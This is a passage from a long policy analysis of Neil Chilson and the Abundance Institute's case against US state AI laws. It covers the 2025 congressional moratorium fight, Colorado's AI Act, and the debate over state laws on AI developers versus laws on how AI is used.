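# Neil Chilson and the Abundance Institute on state AI laws and a federal moratorium

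## Who Neil Chilson is, and how the 2025 moratorium rose and fell

Neil Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that works to remove policy barriers to new technologies. He is a leading critic of US state AI laws and wants Congress, rather than fifty state legislatures, to set most of the rules for AI. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Less than six weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Chilson had defended the moratorium, and he has since argued for a federal law that would override many state AI laws.

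### From the Federal Trade Commission to the Abundance Institute

Chilson holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science, from Harding University and the University of Illinois, and a law degree from George Washington University. He practiced telecommunications law at the firm Wilkinson Barker Knauer before joining the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2014, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *About Neil* (2025), the biography that accompanied his April 2025 testimony there. The FTC enforces federal consumer protection and competition law. Much of its work relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which applies whatever technology a company uses. Lawyers call such a rule a generally applicable law, and Chilson's later case against AI-specific statutes relies heavily on laws of this kind.

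At the FTC, he advised Acting Chairman Maureen Ohlhausen and became the agency's chief technologist (listed as "acting" chief technologist on the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson* page). He worked on the economics of privacy, convened a workshop on what counts as an injury when personal information is leaked or misused, and set up a working group on blockchain. He then led technology policy and related grant-making at Stand Together, the philanthropic network created by the industrialist Charles Koch, according to Stand Together's *Neil Chilson* page. According to the same page, he is the first known human to file AI-generated comments on behalf of bots in a federal regulatory proceeding. He was next a research fellow at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, and then joined the Abundance Institute. He also wrote the book *Getting Out of Control: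 Emergent Leadership in a Complex World*.

The Abundance Institute grew out of that same Utah center. Chris Koopman, its founder and chief executive, helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity in 2018 and later left academic work because he wanted to fix the policy problems he had been studying, according to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. The university announced a partnership with the Institute in March 2025 and said the Institute had a staff of 12. The Institute's first two subjects are AI and energy, and its model is the World Wide Web of the early 1990s, which Koopman says flourished because governments left it alone. He told Deseret News (2025) that the Institute speaks for "businesses, industries and innovators that don't exist yet." Its fundraising page, *Abundance Institute*, describes its mission as creating space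 for emerging technologies to grow and reach their full potential.

The public record only partly shows who funds the Institute. Its fundraising page asks for tax-deductible donations. Siviq, a website that compiles nonprofit tax filings, lists revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853 from the Institute's 2024 filing but doesn't name donors. In late 2024, a critical article in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, reported that almost all of the Institute's staff came from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, which the Charles Koch Foundation and the Huntsman Foundation established with a joint donation. The Institute also belongs to the State Policy Network, a group of conservative think tanks with Koch among its funders. These connections are decent evidence of a shared background in Koch-funded institutions, which Chilson's own résumé fits, but weak evidence about who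 funds the Institute now, since the article cites no grant to the Institute itself.

### Preemption, and how a ban on state laws got into a budget bill

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It follows from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution and applies when a state law conflicts with a federal one or when Congress intends federal law alone to govern a whole field. Congress can also pass a statute that explicitly bars states from doing something, which is called express preemption.

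When Congress overrides state rules, it often replaces them with federal ones. Federal standards for drugs and medical devices displace differing state requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates the manufacturers. But Congress can also bar state rules without replacing them. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, point to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped discriminatory state taxes on electronic commerce without creating a federal tax. (Both men favor preemption, and Kevin Frazier is now a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, according to Stanford Law School's *Kevin Frazier* page.) Their other example from the 1990s, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, seems less apt. It forbade states to keep companies out of the telephone business, but the Federal Communications Commission still regulated those companies. AI developers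 had no such federal regulator in 2025.

The House moratorium would have barred state AI laws for ten years without replacing them. Existing federal statutes and generally applicable state laws would have stayed in force. Congress could have passed an AI law at any point in that period, but the bill did not require it to.

An ordinary bill of this sort usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, a fast-track procedure for legislation on spending, revenue and the debt limit, needs only a simple majority. But the Byrd rule keeps "extraneous" matter out of reconciliation bills, and any senator may object to a provision under it. The presiding officer then decides on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure. If the objection succeeds, the provision's supporters need 60 votes to save it.

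Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most likely to fail two of the rule's six tests. A provision fails if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue. It also fails if its budget effect is merely incidental to another purpose, which in this case appeared to be blocking state regulation.

### The House passes a ten-year ban

Chilson was already promoting his views on federal AI policy before the moratorium appeared. On March 14, 2025, he and a colleague filed a *Comment on Request for Information* with the Trump administration, which was preparing its AI Action Plan, and in April he testified in the House. On May 8, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked witnesses at a hearing about the idea of a moratorium. The majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published the moratorium in a memorandum on Sunday, May 11, two days before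 the committee was due to take up its part of the budget bill, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The committee approved the provision early on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, after Democrats had tried to remove it. The same section gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI, and the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, argued that the ban protected this investment from state laws, according to Bracy in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. This was a weak argument that the ban satisfied the Byrd rule, because the money was for the federal government's own systems, while the ban covered private products in every state.

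The parties were already less united on the issue than the committee vote suggests. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, backed a moratorium through a spokesman, although he had signed Colorado's AI act a year earlier. Some Republicans had practical doubts. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio was unsure that the House ban could get through Senate procedure, although he told Fortune (2025) that "you can't have a patchwork of 50 states." Critics use "patchwork" to mean many differing state AI laws that apply to the same product at once.

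The House changed the wording before it voted. The committee's first text, which Hung (2026) quotes, covered any state law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The final text, section 43201 of H.R. 1, barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" such models or systems that had "entered into interstate commerce." The House also exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that this exemption was meant to protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material.

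What remained was still very broad. The definition of an automated decision system, reprinted in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), covered any computation based on AI, machine learning, statistics or data analysis whose output, such as a score or a recommendation, served to "materially influence or replace human decision making." That could include a plain statistical credit score. The section had exceptions, including one for generally applicable laws that treat AI and comparable software alike. How much state law these exceptions would have saved became one of the main disputes over the section.

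The House Budget Committee voted down the wider bill on May 16, but Republican leaders revived it within days. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the moratorium removed, but the Rules Committee refused. On May 22 the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. Most of the attention had been on taxes and spending, so the vote is weak evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium itself.

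### The Senate turns the ban into a funding condition

The Senate Commerce Committee released its own version on June 5. The House ban had no connection to federal grants, but the Senate text would let the government withhold money from states that regulated AI. The money was $500 million in new funding for the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) grant program, and the committee meant it for infrastructure to support AI models. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, a state could lose its share if the commerce secretary found that it was limiting or regulating AI models.

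This tied the provision directly to federal spending, which gave it a stronger defense against a Byrd rule challenge. It also made the provision a funding condition rather than preemption in the strict sense, because a state could in principle decline the money and keep its laws. The IAPP noted that the bill used the term "temporary pause."

Congress had put about $42 billion into BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law, and a state that risked losing its share would have had little real choice. In late June the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule, but only after the committee had specified that the provision would not make all $42 billion conditional. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* describes a continuing debate over whether the revised text still put the larger sum at risk.

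The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* includes the Abundance Institute among 41 backers of the moratorium. The others include the venture capital firm a16z, Google, Meta and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce; free-market groups such as the Cato Institute and Americans for Prosperity; two members of the Trump administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the AI adviser David Sacks; and the Meat Institute. Much of this coalition had a commercial interest in the outcome.

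The moratorium also had many opponents, including many Republicans. On June 3, state legislators sent Congress a letter opposing it, signed by 260 Republicans, 259 Democrats and one independent. Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general also opposed it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). The House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-line conservatives, turned against it, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky called it federal overreach.

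### The compromise that lasted a weekend

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the Republican who mattered most. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she did not want Congress to suspend it. At a Senate hearing in May, the IAPP reported, she said that "we can't call for a moratorium" until Congress passed its own preemptive legislation. She did not support the moratorium until late June, and then for only about two days, so the GW Regulatory Studies Center's description of her as an early supporter who reversed course is misleading.

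Over the weekend of June 28 and 29, she and Cruz agreed on a new text. It cut the pause to five years, kept the $500 million condition, and let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Those laws could apply to AI only if they did not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden."

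The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, warned that this phrase would lead to lawsuits and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Chilson disagreed, arguing that the wider exemption made those laws more likely to survive. He was probably right that they would fare better than under the earlier text, since the new text explicitly named the subjects they covered. But the burden test applied to all of them, and states would not have known what the test meant until a court interpreted it.

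Blackburn withdrew her support late on Monday, June 30, saying the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She joined Democrat Maria Cantwell of Washington and Republican Susan Collins of Maine in sponsoring an amendment to strike it, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, July 1. Accounts differ on how long the moratorium would have lasted. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) describes a ten-year provision, while Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) describes a five-year ban. Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

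The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium is a poor measure of Senate opinion. The moratorium had defenders, Cruz above all, and nearly all of them must have voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. The vote does show that hardly any senators would stand by the provision alone.

Chilson told Reason that the result was disappointing but not surprising. He said Congress still had to write a federal framework that "keeps the US open for innovation." By September he was suggesting that the moratorium could return together with such a framework. Unlike the proposal the House had passed, this one would replace state rules with federal ones.

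The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote in July that a second attempt would need either another reconciliation bill or a compromise between the parties, and that a compromise was particularly unlikely. At a House hearing in May 2025, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had attacked the moratorium as "blanket immunity" for technology companies, while Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended it. In June 2026 the two published a draft bill to bar state laws aimed at the development of AI models, the Miami Herald reported in *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*.

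## Chilson's case against state AI laws

Chilson argues that an AI model is a general-purpose tool and that its risks come from how people use it. He therefore thinks the law should regulate those uses and hold liable the people who cause harm with a model, rather than the company that built it. He says that one state's rules for models affect people in every other state, and that the cost of complying burdens small firms and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, the most.

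### Who should be liable for harm

Chilson set out his view of liability in his March 2025 comment to the Trump administration, written with Josh Smith, the Abundance Institute's energy policy lead. Chilson and Smith describe models as software with "no inherent consumer risks until applied to specific purposes." They distinguish the developer, which builds a model, from the deployer, which puts it to a particular use. If a bank screens loan applications with a language model, the bank is the deployer and the company that trained the model is the developer. The developer usually can't control how the bank adapts the model or uses its answers. Chilson and Smith write that trial lawyers still have strong financial incentives to sue the developer.

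Chilson and Smith expect broad liability to make developers restrict what their best models can do, or who may have them, because developers can't predict every use. Those restrictions would also hurt harmless users. Fear of lawsuits would also lead developers to stop their models from engaging with some topics and viewpoints, which Chilson and Smith call self-censorship. They expect litigation to hurt small and open-source developers most, because large technology companies can better afford lawyers and compliance staff.

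They cite New York's law on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, as an example of a better approach. The law targets the people who create and distribute harmful deepfakes, not the developers of image generators. They want federal policy to follow the same principle.

The deepfake example suits their principle because a deepfake usually has an obvious culprit who chose to make it. The principle fits less well when nobody intends the harm. A hiring tool might, for example, rank older applicants lower because of patterns in its training data. The employer may be unable to detect this, but the developer chose the data and could have tested for it. If only the employer is liable, the company best placed to fix the fault has less reason to do so. A large employer could demand contractual guarantees from the developer, but a small one probably couldn't.

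Many companies are also both developers and deployers. OpenAI builds models and runs ChatGPT, so Chilson's principle would protect it as a developer and hold it responsible as a deployer. The principle is consistent, but courts would often have to decide whether a particular harm came from the model or the product built on it.

### Colorado's AI Act

In 2022, Chilson and Adam Thierer published a paper warning of what they called a coming onslaught of "algorithmic fairness" rules. Colorado adopted rules of this kind in May 2024, when Governor Polis signed SB 24-205, and Chilson later used the law as one of his main examples of a bad state law.

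The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person in areas such as employment, lending and healthcare. Developers and deployers had a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes the other duties. Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy, complete a detailed impact assessment, notify consumers before using the system and explain its decisions afterward. Developers had to give deployers documentation of foreseeable discrimination risks and a summary of how they had managed their data.

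Chilson and Smith wrote that "no one knows how to implement" the act. Exformation's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) quotes Chilson mocking the act's breadth. He wrote that legislators felt the need to say that calculators and spellcheckers don't count as AI unless they become "a substantial factor ..."

He was right that this was poor drafting. Amendment text from the Colorado General Assembly lists calculators, databases and firewalls among the technologies that are not high-risk unless they make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. But the definition of a high-risk system already included that condition, so the exemption had almost no effect. Still, his joke exaggerates the act's reach. A tool first had to be an AI system, which the act defined as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and an ordinary calculator probably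 doesn't do that.

Colorado's own officials gave Chilson better evidence. When Polis signed the bill, he said he was concerned about its effect on the industry and asked legislators to keep working on it, the Denver Gazette reported. A year later, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told a state senate committee that the act had "unintended and problematic consequences." Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, recommended delaying the act by one year if legislators could not fix it in time. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so his doubts strongly support the complaint that it was unworkable.

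The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. After attempts to amend it failed, legislators used a special session in August 2025 to postpone it to June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a working group that included consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies. On March 17, 2026, the group unanimously backed a replacement, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), which draws on a tracker of state AI bills.

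Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the original act on April 9. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado, and on the same day Weiser agreed to pause enforcement. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) reports that the court blocked enforcement three days later and counts this as the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force. But Arnold & Porter explain that the stay rested on the likelihood that Colorado would replace the act, so it did not settle whether the act was constitutional.

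In May the legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The original never took effect. The new law is much closer to what Chilson recommends:

- It applies Colorado's existing discrimination law to automated decisions, instead of creating a separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination.
- It drops the mandatory risk management policies and impact assessments.
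- Developers are not liable when a deployer uses their product in an unintended way and the result is discriminatory. In other cases, the law divides fault according to each company's responsibility.
- Deployers must tell consumers before they use the technology for a consequential decision. Someone who gets an adverse decision can request their data, correct errors and ask for a human to review the outcome.

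The new law is broader in one respect, because it covers technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" if it materially influences a consequential decision. Chilson's joke about calculators applies better to this definition than to the old one, although the law exempts routine decisions and spreadsheets that require human analysis. The law's scope will depend largely on how the attorney general defines "materially influence" in the rules the law calls for.

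In July 2026 the FTC, Chilson's former agency, proposed a policy statement saying that the new version "poses many of the same concerns" and that the FTC Act may preempt it. The FTC argued that liability pressures developers to alter their models' outputs, perhaps in ways that are themselves unfair or deceptive. This is close to Chilson and Smith's warning about self-censorship. The argument seems harder to make against the new law than against the old one, since the new law mostly applies discrimination rules that Colorado employers and lenders already had to follow.

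Chilson's opponents can also use Colorado as evidence. The working group published its replacement before xAI sued, so the state was already correcting its mistake, although President Trump had criticized such laws in an executive order the previous December. Other states retreated too. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, and Texas narrowed its own so that a discrimination claim requires intent. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that by June 2026 state legislators had largely moved from broad laws on bias to narrower ones on subjects such as chatbots for children and AI in the workplace. But Colorado took two years to correct its mistake, while companies had to prepare for a law whose contents and starting date kept changing.

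### California's rules and the escaping fumes

Defenders of state regulation often call the states laboratories of democracy, where one state can try a policy and others can learn from it. Chilson accepts the comparison but says an experiment has to stay inside the laboratory. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Nicastro (2025) in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*. He called the result "environmental spillover that can choke innovation across the country."

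His example was the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making, which the state adopted in 2025 under its consumer privacy law. They give consumers rights similar to those in Colorado's new law and also require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions. The rules exempt calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets if they do not replace human decision-making. This exemption is much like the clause Chilson ridiculed in Colorado. He mainly objects that the rules force companies that operate nationwide to reengineer their products.

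The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business groups described how this could happen in a June letter to Senate leaders. Companies want to sell one national product, so they design it to comply with the laws of the states that regulate AI. Customers in states without AI laws then get a more limited product too.

One state's law can lead a company to change its product nationwide, but California's rules are not an especially strong example of this. To honor an opt-out, a company must have another way of making the decision, such as a human reviewer. It could offer that option to Californians and keep its automated process everywhere else, depending on the cost of running two versions. A lender that already follows different rules in each state might find this easy, while a startup with a single hiring product might find it cheaper to change the product for everyone.

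State privacy laws suggest how large the costs could become. Exformation reports that nineteen states had passed privacy laws by June 2025, and quotes an executive at a major technology company who doubted that the company "could ever be technically compliant" with all of them. This is one anonymous remark, but it makes the complaint about a patchwork of state laws more credible. However, large technology companies still operate in all of those states, which weakens the complaint.

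Opponents of the moratorium emphasize this last point. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, knew of no clear case in which a company could not comply with two states' AI laws at once. She acknowledged that differing laws cost money. For example, Colorado and Utah had different disclosure requirements, so a company needed a separate process for each, and the relative cost was much higher for a startup. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* argues that almost every other consumer industry, including car manufacturing, has coped with local regulation.

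Weinberg goes further in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. He calls the costs a "rounding error" for the largest companies and says the laws that reach smaller ones mostly require things like transparency and consumer notices. He has seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have materially slowed innovation.

These replies show that state laws have not made a national AI business impossible, but Chilson doesn't need to claim that they have. Spillover can happen without conflicting laws, since one demanding law in a large state could be enough to change a product everywhere. The lack of evidence of harm is also less reassuring than Weinberg suggests, because Colorado's original act, which critics complained about most, never took effect. For the same reason, Chilson can't point to measured damage from it.

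Another common reply is that states act because Congress hasn't. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, calls the states "regulators of first resort" in areas where Congress has been slow to legislate. Exformation argues instead that state laws give Congress an excuse to avoid difficult decisions, so a moratorium would put more pressure on it to act. The history of privacy law gives this argument little support. Before California passed its privacy act in 2018, Congress had no patchwork of comprehensive state privacy laws to use as an excuse, and it still didn't pass a comprehensive law of its own.

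Even so, Chilson's objection applies whether or not Congress has acted, because a California rule that changes a product in Ohio affects people who have no vote in California. His objection is a much stronger argument for a federal standard than for a moratorium without one.

### Laws on building models and laws on using them

The spillover argument is much stronger against state laws on how companies build AI than against laws on how people use it. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, compares the first kind to telling Ford and GM what cars they can make, and the second to speed limits. A state can set its own speed limit without changing the cars its neighbors drive. Lichfield would accept a narrow moratorium on laws that constrain developers, but would let states regulate uses as they like and learn from the results.

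Most state bills concern uses of AI, including roughly three-quarters of those surveyed in Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*. The paper also cautions that a law can appear to regulate use and still force developers to redesign their models, which supports Chilson's case. For instance, if a state made developers fully liable for frauds that other people committed with their models, developers would have to change the models, and those changes would reach every state.

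Spillover is hardest to avoid with laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Because these models are so expensive to train, a developer offers the same one across the country and can't sensibly train another for New York. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, applies to developers of these models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "very light-touch," focused on transparency, and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed the year before.

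New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* says the bill required large developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, review them annually and disclose safety incidents. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with language almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* called this largely redundant, because large developers already had to meet the same requirements in California. The main difference was that New York's attorney general could also punish violations.

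This supports Chilson's claim that one state's rules on models can reach the whole country, but it is weaker support for his claim that the result is a harmful patchwork. When Hochul signed the act that month, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with California's law as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy." Illinois has since passed a frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Rules like these also have fairly mild effects on other states. If California requires a developer to publish its safety plans, for example, people in Ohio lose little and can read the plans too.

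Frontier laws also show a weakness in the idea that models are harmless until someone uses them. Suppose a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The terrorist would be to blame, but the threat of a lawsuit would hardly deter him, and he could never pay for the damage. Someone has to take precautions before the attack, and the developer is often in the best position to do so.

Chilson's concern for small firms applies least to California's and New York's frontier laws, which target large developers. It applies better to laws on uses of AI, such as Colorado's original act, which could burden a startup that sells hiring software. But a state can more easily keep the effects of those laws within its borders, so his other main complaint, about spillover, is stronger against the frontier laws.

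A possible answer in the National Law Review is that complex and varied state laws could discourage investment in AI generally, and so keep startups out of the market even when a law exempts them. The Review also warned that the auditors required by the RAISE Act would lobby against later deregulation, though that warning predates New York's decision to follow California's model. The effect on investment is plausible, but investment in AI has continued to grow rapidly as states have passed their laws.

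## Where Chilson and the moratorium's opponents disagree

On May 19, 2025, three days before the House passed the moratorium, more than 140 organizations wrote to congressional leaders asking them to reject it. The advocacy group Demand Progress heads the list of signatories, which also includes unions, civil rights and consumer groups, and the school superintendents' association. Chilson answered them the next day in a social media thread.

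Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) argues that states are protecting people from harms that Congress has failed to address. It lists chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors or encouraged them to hurt themselves, biased healthcare decisions, and deepfake pornography. It calls the moratorium a "total immunity provision" and says that even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public."

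The groups' best argument is a narrower one, that without state transparency rules, regulators often couldn't enforce even the general laws that the moratorium's supporters promised to leave alone. Laws on negligence or discrimination only work if somebody can find out what an AI system did. A rejected job applicant, for instance, may not know that software ranked her, let alone how.

State attorneys general, who enforce those laws, also objected. Forty of them called the moratorium "neither respectful to states nor responsible public policy" in a letter that Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy quoted in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025). That collection has comments from eight contributors, including Chilson. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress again to oppose a ban (National Association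 of Attorneys General, 2025). They cited scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions with children and older people, and said states needed to be able to respond as the threats changed. Attorneys general have an interest in keeping their powers, but they also know better than most people what existing law covers.

### How many state bills matter

Supporters of the moratorium often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. Chilson used the figure in his own comment, and Adam Thierer told Hendrix that companies faced "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks." The number is about right, but it includes almost any bill to do with AI.

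Narrower counts leave out different things. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) compares a very broad Vanderbilt University database with an IAPP tracker that lists only bills applying to private organizations across industries. It was written for the Consumer Federation of America, which had signed the coalition letter. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, uses MultiState figures that separate out the laws regulating AI companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) leaves out bills that only mention AI, changes to criminal law, and subjects such as elections, housing and public education.

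| Count | What it includes | Bills in 2025 | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | Almost any AI bill | 1,065 | 219 |
| MultiState, in Hayden | AI-related bills | 1,136 | 136, of which 26 directly regulate AI companies |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private developers or deployers | 210 | 20, including some still awaiting a governor's decision |
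| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | Private-sector bills that apply across industries | 56 | 6 |

Many of the bills in the broad counts concern the government itself. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common theme was public-sector governance, with 223 bills. Others set up task forces or provide funding. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, was an early critic of state AI bills, but he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) that the vast majority were harmless.

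The 1,000 figure is a very poor measure of regulation, but some of the opponents' replies are weak too. Winters and Weiland point out that AI bills made up only about 0.4% of all state legislation, though that share doesn't measure the burden on an AI company. Twenty-six new laws regulating AI companies in one year is not a trivial number, especially for a small firm.

Hayden also examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, put specific duties on developers or deployers. He sees a growing consensus on goals such as safety and transparency. But states can agree on goals and still give companies different instructions. The Future of Privacy Forum found that states continue to define AI, chatbots and frontier models differently. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, says in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that this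 inconsistency is a bigger problem than any single rule. That inconsistency is a better argument for Chilson's side than the number of bills.

The number of state AI bills in 2026 is a poor guide to the number of laws. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, counted 726 bills pending in March, including a Hawaii bill that would make deployers run risk management programs much like those in Colorado's original act. By June, Engine had counted more than 1,500 bills introduced in 45 states. States had enacted only 109 AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

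A count of bills doesn't show how much each one matters. Engine reports that Tennessee's SB 1493 makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to do things as ordinary as simulating human conversation. If that description is right, this one law could worry chatbot companies more than all the task forces and study committees combined.

### Whether existing law is enough

Chilson's main answer to the coalition was that existing law already covers most of the harms it listed. In passages Lichfield quoted, Chilson wrote that civil rights laws, privacy laws and many other safeguards were "completely unaffected" by the moratorium. He said the fear that AI companies could do as they liked was hyperbole. He wrote that a company that deliberately designed an algorithm to cause foreseeable harm would probably face civil and perhaps criminal liability.

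Chilson conceded that the moratorium might block some rules requiring companies to tell customers that they are talking to an AI. But he said states could easily rewrite such rules to cover all similar systems, whether or not they use AI.

Chilson also attacked the letter's medical evidence, which is thin. The groups wrote that AI programs had made healthcare decisions that "led to adverse and biased outcomes," but did not identify any program or patient. Their only citation was a December 2023 Axios article about bias in diagnosis.

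The groups also argued that protecting people from new technologies, as with the automobile, encourages innovation and adoption. Chilson replied that adoption comes before regulation. The history of the car partly supports each side. States regulated driving early, and this did not stop the car from spreading. Connecticut, for example, set a speed limit in 1901, when very few Americans owned a car. But people clearly didn't wait for federal safety standards before buying cars, since Congress did not pass a general law on vehicle safety standards until 1966, when most households had a car.

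The groups' citations partly support Chilson. The groups wrote that many attorneys general had shown interest in enforcing their states' laws and that the moratorium would bar them from doing so. But the documents they cited from California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Oregon are guidance on AI, and at least the California and Massachusetts documents explain how existing laws apply to it. The Alabama document is a request that Congress ban the Chinese AI service DeepSeek from government devices, which has little to do with enforcing state law. The Texas example is more relevant, since the state's attorney general had opened investigations into the chatbot company Character.AI and several social media platforms.

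Some critics of the moratorium also prefer general laws. Jake Karr of New York University called the provision "a bad law" but told Hendrix that many state laws targeting particular technologies had been rash and open to constitutional challenge. He thought broad privacy statutes and ordinary tort claims had done more good.

However, general laws have gaps. Lichfield noted that AI might enable harms that no existing law covers. Chilson's reply does little to make it easier to find out what an AI system did. He also assumed that the moratorium would not affect general laws.

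### What the House text would have saved

Chilson told Hendrix that the House ban on laws "regulating" AI raised a simple question: "Does a law or rule single out AI for regulation?" Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed, because a law can regulate something without singling it out. A speed limit regulates trucks even though it applies to every vehicle. The bill's structure supports Venzke's reading, because its drafters would hardly have needed the exception they wrote for generally applicable laws if the ban had never covered those laws.

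Under U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, a civil law qualified for the exception if it met these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning in a way that helps people adopt AI.
- It puts no substantive requirement on AI, including civil liability, unless federal law imposes the requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on non-AI systems with "comparable functions."
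- It charges no fee or bond unless the amount is reasonable and the law treats AI like comparable systems.

The drafters joined these conditions with "and," so under a literal reading a law had to meet all of them, and hardly any general law could. Negligence law, for example, does not exist to remove obstacles to AI. Venzke made this objection, as did Brody (2025) in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*. The committee's first draft, *Subtitle C—Communications* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025), listed removing obstacles and streamlining procedures as separate conditions, also joined by "and." The House later combined those two with "or" but left the other "and" in place.

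Chilson said the moratorium was not meant to block general-purpose laws, and a court might well have agreed. Judges try to avoid readings that leave a clause with almost no effect, and a literal reading would have left the clause protecting general laws with almost none. But judges start with the text, so Chilson was too confident in calling those laws "completely unaffected."

The phrase "comparable functions" caused another problem. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports pointed out that people value AI largely because it does things that nothing did before, such as making realistic deepfakes or screening thousands of job applicants, so there may be no comparable system to treat "in the same manner." The bill's definition of automated decision systems was also so broad that it covered much ordinary software, which therefore could not serve as the non-AI comparison. Brody concluded that the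 ban would block state civil law wherever someone made meaningful use of a computer. Courts would probably have rejected that result, but he was right to expect years of litigation.

Chilson had criticized similarly broad definitions in Colorado's act. He worried less about breadth in the moratorium because he thought its purpose was only to protect the $500 million for federal computer systems. This is one of his weaker arguments, since the ban reached far beyond those systems.

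### Four cases

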